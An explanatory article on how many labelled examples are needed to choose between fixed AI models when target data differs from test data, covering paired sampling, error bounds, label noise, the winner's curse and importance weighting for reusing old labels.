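# How few labelled examples are enough to choose between AI models on data unlike their test data

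## Choosing a model as a ranking problem

Model selection with limited labels means picking, from several finished AI models, the one that will do best on new data when only a small part of that data has checked answers. Organisations face this task whenever they use an existing model instead of training their own. They have many to choose from. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) counted more than 1.9 million pretrained models on the Hugging Face site. Statisticians have studied a closely related problem, ranking and selection, since the 1950s, with uses in agriculture, clinical trials and factory simulation.

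A hospital choosing software to read chest X-rays is a typical case. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) considers several candidate models, with labelled images from one institution and unlabelled images from another. Performance varies widely between institutions, so test results from the first are not enough to choose a model for the second. The paper proposes a score that needs no labels from the new institution. Kay and colleagues are wary of label-free scores in general, because studies found that many earlier ones correlated poorly or even negatively with accuracy on the new data. These findings explain the interest in labelling a few of the new examples.

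In the general setting, a team chooses among m candidates, which are trained models that stay fixed during the selection. The source data are the labelled examples on which their developers trained or tested them. The target data are what the chosen model will be used on, and the team has a pool of n unlabelled target examples. It can afford b audit labels, which are trusted and costly judgements, with b far smaller than n. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, define the best candidate as the one that would score highest if all n examples were labelled.

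Suppose a team is choosing between two yes/no classifiers, A and B. On the target data, A is right 90% of the time and B 85%, a gap (Δ) of five percentage points. Exactly one of them is right on 15% of examples, and this share is called the discordance rate (d). It follows that both are right on 80% of examples, both are wrong on 5%, only A is right on 10% and only B is right on 5%. The team knows neither accuracy and has to find out that A is better using few labelled examples.

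### Why the order is easier to learn than the scores

Suppose the audit sample happens to be harder than the pool and lowers each classifier's accuracy by six points, from 90% to 84% for A and from 85% to 79% for B. The team still picks A, because subtracting one score from the other removes any error they share. Testing both candidates on the same examples encourages shared error, since a hard batch tends to lower both scores. An error in only one candidate's score does not cancel, so an automatic grader that overrates B by six points would reverse the choice.

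Chance also affects the ranking of models less than it affects their scores. With b labels, the typical error of a measured accuracy shrinks as 1/√b, so halving it takes four times as many. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, contrast this with the probability of picking the wrong candidate, which for well-behaved scores falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−bI) for some constant I. At that rate, if 50 labels leave a 20% chance of a wrong pick, 200 labels leave a chance of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

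However, I is unknown beforehand, and it is tiny when two candidates are nearly equal. Glynn and Juneja's main result is that, for broad classes of scores with no upper limit (such as profit per trade), no procedure can guarantee a chosen error probability with a finite expected number of samples, even if the true gap always exceeds some minimum. This result doesn't apply to right-or-wrong scores, because they lie between 0 and 1.

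In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed in first place in 94% of 1,000 random draws of half the test's 899 questions. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the full test, which defines the winner, includes the questions in each half. Yet even the full test cannot separate two models less than about two points apart at the usual 95% confidence level.

The evidence is mixed on whether models keep the same order when they are tested on different data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that although scores on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, carry over poorly to other image tests, models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on those tests too. By contrast, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) finds that, on the task of working out which words in a text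 refer to the same thing, the order of the models changes between datasets that purport to test the same ability.

Kay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' accuracy on source and target data sometimes rises together almost in a straight line, and sometimes shows no correlation or a negative one. For part of their own benchmark, they selected four tasks where using the supplied validation data to choose a model loses more than one point of accuracy. The tasks are identifying animals in camera-trap pictures, land use in satellite images, toxic comments and tumours in tissue slides. Because they were selected for this failure, these tasks can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

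### Three ways the data can change

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for a given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night, when the pictures are darker but the correct label for a pedestrian is unchanged. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example with text, in which two social platforms attract different posts but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both.

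Sometimes the classes become more or less common, while the examples within each class look the same as before. For instance, a clinic in an outbreak sees more sick patients with the same symptoms. This is called label shift or prior probability shift, and it can reverse a ranking on its own. The best candidate in Kay and colleagues' toxic-comment task was right on 98% of the majority class and only 54% of the minority class. A hypothetical rival that is right on 90% of each class would have an overall accuracy of 90% whatever the mix. When the minority class makes up 10% of comments, the first model is more accurate overall, at 93.6%. When it makes up 30%, the first model's accuracy falls to 84.8%, below the rival's. The ranking reverses when the minority share passes about 18%.

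Candidates with similar weaknesses may keep their order when the data changes. In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026), models that detect defects in images lost up to about half of their F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed defects and false alarms) when defects became rarer, but their ranking stayed the same. Those models came from different strategies for picking training examples, so they varied less than the models a team would usually choose between. The result is therefore only weak evidence that unrelated models would keep their order.

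The hardest case is concept shift, where the correct answer for the same input changes. In content moderation, this happens when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image filters on pairs with identical images but opposite correct decisions under different policies. The old labels are then wrong, and rebalancing the data cannot correct them.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows the practical difference with a system that answers a request only when it is confident enough. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Weighting the old examples to match the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the right answers changed but the inputs did not, weighting could not help because it corrects only for changes in the inputs. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped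 when the change was small, but it cut the share of requests answered roughly in half. After a larger change, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

A team may not notice any of this from the model's behaviour. Safety classifiers are deployed on the assumption that future inputs will resemble their calibration data, and *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cites cases where accuracy collapsed while confidence stayed high. Audit labels from the target data are valuable because they reflect whatever has changed, including changes the team has not thought of.

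### Four goals, and the price of a wrong pick

How many labels a choice needs depends on what the team wants to know. If four candidates have true accuracies of 90%, 89.7%, 85% and 70%, finding the single best means telling 90% from 89.7%, which takes a great many labels. If the team will accept any candidate within a stated margin of the best, and the top two both qualify, it doesn't need to tell them apart. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) treats this "goal softening" as one of the two principles that make choosing by order work. Ranking all the candidates, as a public leaderboard does, requires enough labels to separate every close pair.

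Finding a model that clears a threshold differs from ranking models, because each model is compared with a fixed number and shared errors no longer cancel. The six-point error that left A ahead of B would also put the estimate for A at 84%, below an 88% threshold that A actually clears. Safety requirements often take this form, and they are even harder to check when the harms are rare.

Studies define the margin for "near-best" differently, which matters when comparing their results. Okanovic and colleagues measure it in percentage points of accuracy. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a fraction of the best score, so a 1% margin below a best score of 50% is half a percentage point.

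Two quantities describe how badly a procedure does. Selection error is the probability that it picks a candidate other than the best. Regret is how much worse the picked candidate performs than the best one. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) connects them to two kinds of loss: selection error charges the same for every wrong pick, while regret charges in proportion to the shortfall. Averaged over repetitions,

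expected regret = Σ (probability of picking candidate j) × (best accuracy − accuracy of j).

With two candidates this is simply selection error times Δ.

Suppose two models are right 90% and 89.8% of the time, and the team picks the worse one in 45% of audits, hardly better than a coin toss. Expected regret is 0.09 percentage points, or nine extra mistakes per 10,000 cases. If the accuracies are instead 90% and 60%, and the team picks the worse model in only 2% of audits, expected regret is 0.6 points, nearly seven times as much. All of that regret comes from the one audit in 50 that picks the worse model, which leads to 3,000 extra mistakes per 10,000 cases.

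Okanovic and colleagues' experiments show the same contrast. For each task, they took the budget at which their method found the best candidate 80% of the time and recorded the 95th-percentile shortfall, which only one run in twenty exceeded. This shortfall was 0.24 points for judging whether two questions are duplicates and 10 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Budgets, guarantees and what a label costs

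A fixed-budget design sets the number of labels in advance and aims to make the best choice it can with them. A fixed-confidence design sets an acceptable chance of choosing wrongly, say 5%, and continues labelling until it can guarantee that figure. The guarantee usually assumes that the best candidate leads by some minimum gap. Without that assumption, or a willingness to accept a near-best candidate, labelling can continue almost indefinitely when two models are nearly equal. Fixed budgets are common in practice. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes language-model evaluations that test every item equally often even after the estimates are precise.

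Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, object that both designs leave out what the choice is worth. They would minimise the cost of sampling plus the expected cost of a wrong pick, which sets both the budget and the error level. Suppose choosing B over A means 5,000 extra mistakes over the model's working life, at $10 each. A label that lowers the chance of a wrong pick by one percentage point then saves $500 in expectation, and is worth buying at $50. This approach seems right where a mistake can be given a dollar value. Safety teams often cannot agree on that value, which is a decent reason to keep using the two older designs.

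Labels in safety work can be very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human baselines for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require over 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars. That covers only the human results to compare models against, not the work of judging the models' output. Human red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, is also slow because each finding needs a skilled person's attention.

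Long agent runs also cost money to produce. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, measures autonomous hacking on a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. It allows each run up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and averages the results of ten runs per model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, and that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers have cut the computation for fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking, but only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agent tests.

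### One label for every candidate, or one for every output

When an expert labels an X-ray "pneumonia", a computer can check every candidate's existing prediction against that label, so the expert's work does not grow with the number of candidates, m. A and B give yes/no answers, so exactly one is right whenever they disagree. The team can therefore measure their 15% discordance rate on the unlabelled pool, but it needs expert labels to learn which classifier is right.

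The same approach can sometimes work for free text. Durmazkeser and colleagues collect one reference answer per question and score every candidate's reply by its similarity to that answer. They restrict their method to this setting, which excludes human preferences and language models acting as judges. A reference answer is plausible for a translation or a sum, but much less so for judging whether a reply to a distressed user was harmful, because two replies can share most of their words and differ in the one sentence that makes one of them harmful.

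When outputs can't be scored against a reference answer, someone has to judge each one separately, and an agent that behaves differently from run to run needs several judgements per task. With ten candidates and 100 examples, a classification audit needs 100 labels. Judging one written reply from each candidate on every example takes 1,000 judgements, and judging eight runs of each agent takes 8,000.

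## How many labels a random sample needs

The simplest way to choose between models is to draw examples at random from the target pool, have an expert label them, and pick the model that gets the most right. Random sampling needs no old labels and no assumptions about how the data has changed, as long as the pool resembles the data the model will be used on. It is the baseline for more elaborate methods, which are worth using only if they reach the same selection error with fewer labels.

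### Scoring both candidates on the same examples

For each labelled example, let D be 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of D over the sample is A's measured accuracy minus B's, so the team picks A when the average is above zero. D is 1 on 10% of examples, −1 on 5% and 0 on the other 85%, so its mean, the accuracy gap Δ, is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.

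The number of labels depends on how much D varies. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. Since D² is 1 whenever exactly one candidate is right, and 0 otherwise, the mean of D² is the discordance rate d. This gives

Var(D) = d − Δ² = 0.15 − 0.0025 = 0.1475.

Over n examples, the average of D has a standard error (its typical distance from the true gap) of √((d − Δ²)/n), and for large n it roughly follows a normal distribution. The team picks wrongly when the average falls below zero, which is a distance Δ below its expected value. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its mean 5% of the time. Setting Δ equal to z = 1.645 standard errors and solving for n gives

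n = z²(d − Δ²)/Δ² = 2.706 × 0.1475/0.0025 ≈ 160.

So 160 labels pick the better model 95% of the time.

If the team instead tests each candidate on its own sample, the two variances add up. They are 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 for A and 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 for B, or 0.2175 together. The same calculation then gives about 235 labels per model, or 470 in all. Testing both candidates on the same sample halves the total to 235, because each label can score both. The total falls further, to 160, because mistakes the candidates share cancel in the difference between their accuracies.

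Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this second saving free because the same questions tend to be hard even for unrelated models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful. The size of the saving depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. If B were never right where A was wrong, d would be 5% and about 50 labels would be enough. If the two models failed independently, d would be 22% and the count would go back up to 235.

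The team knows d from the unlabelled pool, so Δ is the only unknown in the formula. The team can replace Δ with the smallest gap it cares about. With more than two possible answers, two candidates can give different wrong answers, so their disagreement rate is only an upper limit on d.

These counts apply to accuracy. Two candidates with identical predictions have the same accuracy, which a team can tell without labels. But they may differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which matters if a person is to take over the least confident cases. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, studied this kind of comparison. In ten tests with image classifiers, finding the exact winner took 68–91% of a pool of 10,000 labels. The share was this high partly because Kuboyama required certainty about which candidate wins on the pool, not just a 95%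 chance. Still, a team that selects on confidence shouldn't expect 160 labels to be enough.

### Picking the better model and proving that it is better

A 95% chance of picking the better model does not guarantee strong evidence that it is better. On 160 examples, the team should expect about 24 on which exactly one model is right, split 16 to 8 in A's favour. If the models were equally good, a split at least that favourable to A would still occur 7.6% of the time. The typical result of this audit would therefore fail a one-sided test at the 5% level, even though the team would choose the right model.

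To pass such a test reliably, the average of D has to clear a bar of 1.645 standard errors, not just zero. For it to do so 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the expected gap must be another 0.842 standard errors above the bar:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (d − Δ²)/Δ² ≈ 365.

With 160 labels, the audit would pass the test about half the time at best. A team that has to deploy one of two new models, and has no prior reason to favour either, can pick the higher scorer, which takes 160 labels. If B is already in use and replacing it is expensive, or if a regulator wants evidence, 365 labels is the better guide.

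Miller gives a version of this formula for a two-sided test, which allows for either model being better. It would raise the number of labels needed from 365 to about 463. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, assuming the per-question difference has a variance of 1/9. Miller derives the 1/9 from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between models. This looks like an arithmetic slip, because those conditions give 1/12, and so about 727 questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a 2020 finding that many standard language test sets are too small to reliably detect the gaps that papers claim to have found on them.

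Language models add noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In an example of Miller's where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions are in the sample. Repeats are worth collecting when one reference answer can score all of them, but not when an expert must judge each separately.

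### What small gaps cost

Because Δ is squared in the formula, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels.

| Gap (Δ) | Discordance rate (d) | Labels to pick correctly 95% of the time | Labels for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | 38 | 87 |
| 5 points | 15% | 160 | 365 |
| 1 point | 15% | 4,060 | 9,270 |
| 1 point | 5% | 1,350 | 3,090 |

The last row is probably more typical of a one-point gap than the row above, since models with nearly equal accuracy, such as two versions of the same system, are often similar in other ways. Even so, 1,350 expert labels is far beyond a budget of a few hundred.

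Choosing the worse model loses less when the gap is small, which makes up for much of this. Suppose the team has 160 labels, the gap is one point and d is 5%. It will pick the worse model about 29% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.29 points. With the original five-point gap, it picks the worse model only 5% of the time but loses five points when it does, so the expected regret is almost the same, at 0.25 points.

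With d at 15% and 160 labels, expected regret is highest when the gap between the two models is about 2.3 points. At that gap, the team picks the wrong model about 23% of the time and loses about half a point on average. The average loss is smaller at any other gap, so a team that cares about regret can set its budget without knowing the gap. This seems to me the strongest argument for plain random sampling when only two candidates are left.

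Additional labels also bring diminishing gains in precision. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that accepting a margin of ±2.5 points on a model's score cut the cost of a large benchmark by 80%.

### More than two candidates

With m candidates, the best one has m − 1 rivals, and any of them might come out ahead by luck. By the union bound, the chance that at least one does is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 5% with ten candidates, the team can hold each rival to 5%/9, or about 0.56%, which raises z from 1.645 to 2.54. If every rival trails by five points and d is 15%, the number of labels needed rises from 160 for two candidates to about 380 for ten and about 640 for 100. Fifty times as many candidates therefore need only four times as many labels, as long as each label can be used to score all of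 them.

Even these figures are conservative. The union bound adds up each rival's chance of outscoring the best model by luck, as if no two rivals could do so on the same sample. The calculation also assumes that every rival is exactly five points behind. In practice, most trail by more, and a rival 15 points behind adds almost nothing to the risk of choosing the wrong model.

However, the calculation relies on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where it is less reliable. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation because it holds for independent values between −1 and 1, whatever their distribution. It limits the chance of a wrong pick to e^(−nΔ²/2). Reducing that limit to 5% takes about 2,400 labels for two candidates, 15 times as many as the normal approximation gives, and about 4,150 for ten.

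Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of D, so it must hold even in the worst case, where on every example exactly one of the two models is right and the variance is close to 1. The actual variance is 0.1475, nearly seven times smaller. The remaining factor of about 2.2 arises because the exponential formula overstates the tail of a normal distribution.

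Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, use a sharper tool, Cramér's theorem, which takes account of how often D is zero. Written in terms of d and Δ, their result is

chance of a wrong pick or a tie ≤ (1 − d + √(d² − Δ²))ⁿ.

For A and B the expression in brackets is 0.9914, so about 350 labels guarantee a less than 5% chance of choosing the wrong model, and about 600 do so for ten candidates. The bound falls exponentially, as Glynn and Juneja describe, with their constant I equal to 0.0086. In an example from Dorner and Hardt with 1,500 noisy labels, Cramér's theorem guarantees a correct choice among more than 17 models, while Hoeffding's inequality can't guarantee a correct choice between even two. When a theoretical paper calls for thousands of labels, it's worth checking which inequality produced that number.

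### Where the normal approximation fails

The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent values are roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested them on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, checking how often each interval contained the true accuracy. The standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. When a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width, as if the model's accuracy were known exactly.

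Comparisons between two models have the same problem, and have it at larger sample sizes, because only the few examples where one model is right and the other is wrong help to tell them apart. In a sample of 20, A and B should differ in correctness on only three examples. There is a 4% chance that they differ on none, in which case the normal interval for the gap is zero with no margin of error.

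For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near 0% and 100%. For two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between them. Their main simulations favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true accuracies from the same flat distribution it assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on the normal approximation. Miller recommends the normal approximation, but for evaluations with many questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

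A Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that A is better, which is what a team is likely to want to know. A simple version uses only the examples where exactly one model is right and starts by assuming that every possible split of those examples between the models is equally likely. If A is right on 16 of them and B on 8, the probability that A is better is about 95%.

Small samples also produce ties. With 50 labels, A scores higher 77% of the time, B scores higher 13% of the time, and they tie 10% of the time. The normal formula gives an 82% chance of a correct pick, which is accurate only if the team breaks ties with a coin toss. Ties on single examples are far more common. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compared nine toxicity classifiers and found that 88% of the comparisons were ties after the outputs were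 rounded to yes or no. Rankings built from such comparisons needed more comparisons to become stable.

All the counts so far assume independent examples, but examples often come in related groups. A hospital's pool may hold several X-rays of one patient, and a reading test may ask several questions about one passage. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for such clusters. On one reading test, allowing for them made the standard error about three times as large, so each question counted as only about a ninth of an independent one. On another, it made the standard error only 10% larger.

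Suppose the pool has four X-rays per patient, and the values of D for one patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, and the team needs 400 labels instead of 160. It would do better to label one X-ray from each of 160 patients. If it labels whole clusters, it should calculate the error from differences between clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals are still too narrow in small samples, even with this correction.

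### Whether to label each example twice

Experts make mistakes, so teams often have several of them label each example and take the majority vote. Dorner and Hardt show that when choosing between two yes/no classifiers, it is usually better to spend the same money on single labels for more examples.

If each label is right with probability q, and mistakes are equally likely whichever model is right, the expected value of D shrinks from Δ to (2q − 1)Δ. With labels that are 90% accurate, the five-point gap looks like four points, and the team needs about 250 labels instead of 160. A majority vote of three such labels is right 97.2% of the time, which raises the apparent gap to 4.7 points. The team then needs only about 180 examples, but with three labels each, that makes about 540 labels.

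Labelling three times as many examples once each is generally better than taking a vote of three labels on each example, because the vote can enlarge the apparent gap by a factor of at most 1.5, while the extra examples shrink the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt prove that single labels are better once the budget is large enough. For small budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies, gaps and label quality by computer, and single labels were best in every one.

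Their result assumes that new examples are nearly free. This is true of stored X-rays but not of agent tests, where one more run may cost more than a second label for an existing run. The result applies to choosing a model, not to measuring its accuracy, and it can fail when mistakes in the labels favour the worse model.

In that last case, labelling more examples makes the wrong choice more certain. Suppose the experts are always right on the examples that only B gets right, but right just 70% of the time on those that only A gets right. This could happen if B learned from the same experts and picked up their habits. A's expected advantage on its examples falls from ten points to four, B keeps its five, and B appears to lead by a point. A majority vote of three raises 70% to 78.4% and puts A ahead by 0.7 points, provided the experts err independently. Voting doesn't help if they share a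 misconception. A sensible precaution is to collect several labels for each example in a small batch, to see where experts disagree, before switching to single labels.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The candidate that comes first in an audit is likely to be good, but it is also likely to have been lucky, so its measured score is too high on average. This is called the winner's curse. Suppose two candidates are equally accurate, d is 15%, and the team labels 160 examples. The winner's measured accuracy will be about 1.2 points above its true accuracy, on average. The effect grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. It is largest when the candidates are close, because a candidate that is far ahead wins on almost any sample.

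In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used simulations to measure how far the top score overstates a model's true accuracy. Each test had 500 questions, and every candidate had the same true accuracy of about 60%. The top score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. In a similar simulation with 50 candidates, the usual 95% interval around the top score contained the true value only 49% of the time, and was too high whenever it missed.

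Picking the candidate with the highest audit score tends to inflate the winner's score, but if each candidate enters the audit once, this gives the team no reason to choose another. The choice becomes less reliable when some developers get more attempts than others. Zhang and colleagues compared two developers whose versions were all equally good and were scored on the same questions. The first submitted the best of three versions. The second won 48% of the time when it also chose from three versions, and 94% of the time when it chose from 50. A fair audit should therefore have each developer choose a version before seeing any audit labels.

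The size of the effect in practice is less clear. Zhang and colleagues also tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. However, the reference value is for a rule that picks a prompt at random, with somewhat better odds for higher scorers, so part of the difference comes from comparing two different rules. When they compared the winner's score with the expected result of picking the top scorer, the excess was only 0.22 points. This figure is probably too low, because they calculated it as if the observed scores were the true ones, which leaves out any luck in those scores. The real inflation could be anywhere between the two estimates.

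The standard remedy is to choose the model on some labels and measure it on others. When labels are scarce, this makes the choice less reliable. If the team keeps back half of its 160 labels, its chance of picking A falls from 95% to 88%. Zhang and colleagues propose splitting the examples many times, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averaging the results. In their simulations this removed nearly all of the bias, but the estimate is for the weighted mixture of candidates, not the single model the team will deploy.

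A team that only needs to choose a model can use every label to compare the candidates and ignore the winner's score. If the winner must also clear a threshold, such as 88% accuracy, an overestimate of a point or two could decide whether it passes, so the team should buy a fresh set of labels to score the winner alone.

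## Reusing old labels from different data

Most teams already have some labels. The developers tested the candidate models on source data, often with thousands of labels, and the results rank the candidates. If that ranking holds on the target data, the team can pick the best candidate without labelling any of it. If it doesn't, the team may still be able to correct the old results for the change in the data.

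### How well the old order holds up

Reusing old labels often works well in image recognition. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on the source data strongly predicted accuracy on the target data across many architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. This was true for satellite images, camera-trap pictures and variants of two standard photograph collections. The correlation was weaker for tissue slides and some artificially corrupted photographs.

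Results for language models are more mixed. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models that turn text into numerical vectors, and the rankings on two natural text collections had a correlation of 0.958. For AI agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 across six benchmarks.

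Two papers give conflicting accounts of a well-known 2019 study that rebuilt the ImageNet test from new photographs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new version but kept their order, while *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites it as showing that ranks fall. The first account seems more likely, since Miller and colleagues also found strong correlations on ImageNet variants.

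Even a very high correlation between source and target accuracy may not help much in choosing between the top models. Suppose the candidates' source accuracies are spread evenly from 50% to 90%, and each one's target accuracy is lower by the same amount, give or take about a point. The correlation is then above 0.99, but if the top two are one point apart on the source data, their order still has about a 24% chance of reversing on the target data.

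This may explain an apparent conflict. Miller and colleagues found strong correlations on satellite images and camera-trap pictures, but Kay and colleagues found that choosing on the supplied validation data loses more than one point of accuracy on four tasks, including these two. All four come from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real changes such as new cameras or hospitals. Most of its datasets supply validation data from the training conditions and more from different conditions. For the WILDS baseline models, choosing on the second kind gave equal or better performance on the target data. An earlier study of other datasets found the opposite, so there is no general rule about which old data to trust.

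A model ranking based on old labels may hold much better on one new dataset than on another. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, trained 11 image models on pictures that swallowable cameras took at a Norwegian hospital, then tested them on pictures from Germany and India. The Norwegian ranking agreed substantially with the German one but only weakly with the Indian one. The model that ranked first in Norway also ranked first on one of the new datasets, but was in the middle on the other. The datasets also used different labelling conventions, which could explain part of the change in rankings.

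Models with higher source accuracy sometimes have lower target accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed this on several real datasets and argued that earlier studies could have missed it because of which models they compared. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how it can happen. An object's colour matched the right answer 98% of the time in the training data but only 2% of the time in the shifted data. A classifier that relied on colour scored nearly 99% on the first and 14% on the second. One that used only shape stayed near 85% on both, so choosing by source accuracy would select the colour classifier and lower target accuracy by about 71 points.

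*ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that methods for predicting target accuracy without labels also fail when the data contains misleading cues of this kind. On groups of images without strong misleading cues, the predictions of five such methods had an average rank correlation of 0.64 to 0.79 with the models' true performance.

How much the target data differs from the source data also matters. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tuned eight prediction methods on seven engineering datasets, using only source data. It then tested whether larger gains on the source data meant larger gains on the target data, measuring the quality of each method's error ranges rather than its accuracy. The rank correlation between the gains was 0.40 when source and target data overlapped, and 0.04 when the source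 contained little or nothing like the target. In the second case, the tuned version beat the default 49% of the time.

I think the old ranking is useful mainly for dropping candidates that trail far behind. Even then, the team should ask whether the leaders could be relying on a cue that will be missing from the new data.

### Weighting old examples to match the new mix

Under covariate shift, the team can do better than use the old scores unchanged. Suppose a hospital's old X-rays came mostly from fixed machines, but half of its new ones come from portable bedside machines.

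| Machine | Share of old X-rays | Share of new X-rays | A right | B right | Exactly one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90% | 50% | 92% | 94% | 10% |
| Portable | 10% | 50% | 88% | 76% | 20% |

On the new X-rays, these figures give the same accuracies as before, 90% for A and 85% for B, and exactly one of them is right on 15%. On the old X-rays, A is right on 91.6% and B on 92.2%, so the team would wrongly choose B from the old labels, and more of those labels would only make it more confident in that choice.

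The remedy is to count each old example in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the target data. This is its importance weight,

w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x),

where p_T(x) and p_S(x) are the probabilities of input x in the target and source data. A fixed-machine image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a portable one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. With D as before (1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is), the weighted estimate of the gap from n old labels is

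(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)Dᵢ.

To see why this works, take the average of wD over the source data:

Σ p_S(x) × [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] × E[D | x] = Σ p_T(x) × E[D | x] = Δ.

The source probabilities cancel and leave the average of D over the target data, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples. In the hospital's case, 0.9 × 0.56 × (−2) + 0.1 × 5 × 12 gives the correct five-point lead for A.

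This requires E[D | x], the expected value of D for a given input, to be the same in both datasets, as it is under covariate shift. Every kind of input in the target data must also occur in the source data, because otherwise calculating its weight would involve dividing by zero.

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace this use of weights to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In 2007, Sugiyama and colleagues applied it to model selection and called the method importance-weighted cross-validation. Active testing uses the same weights to correct for a team's deliberate over-sampling of some examples.

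In practice the team doesn't know the two probabilities and has to estimate their ratio. One common way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no expert labels. If the two pools are the same size and the classifier gives an old image an 80% chance of being new, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

### How many fresh labels an old label is worth

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few heavy examples can decide it. The variance of the weighted estimate is

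(E_T[wD²] − Δ²)/n,

where E_T is an average over the target data. For fresh labels the variance is (d − Δ²)/n, so the only difference is the weight inside the average. If the candidates disagree equally often on heavy and light examples, E_T[wD²] equals d × E[w²], with E[w²] averaged over the source data. Then n old labels are worth about

n/E[w²]

fresh ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

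For the X-rays, E[w²] is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5², or about 2.78, so by this measure 500 old labels are worth about 180 fresh ones. For comparing A and B, they are worth only about 140, because the two classifiers disagree more often on the heavily weighted portable images. The team can check this before relying on the old labels, because it can see where the classifiers disagree.

With 500 old labels, the team would pick B about 66% of the time using the unweighted scores. Weighting reduces that to about 6%.

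How much the labels lose depends on how the data have changed. Suppose that a single measurement, such as brightness, describes each image and follows a normal distribution. Let the target have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the source have mean 0 and a smaller standard deviation s. Then

E[w²] = s²/√(2s² − 1), provided s² is greater than 1/2.

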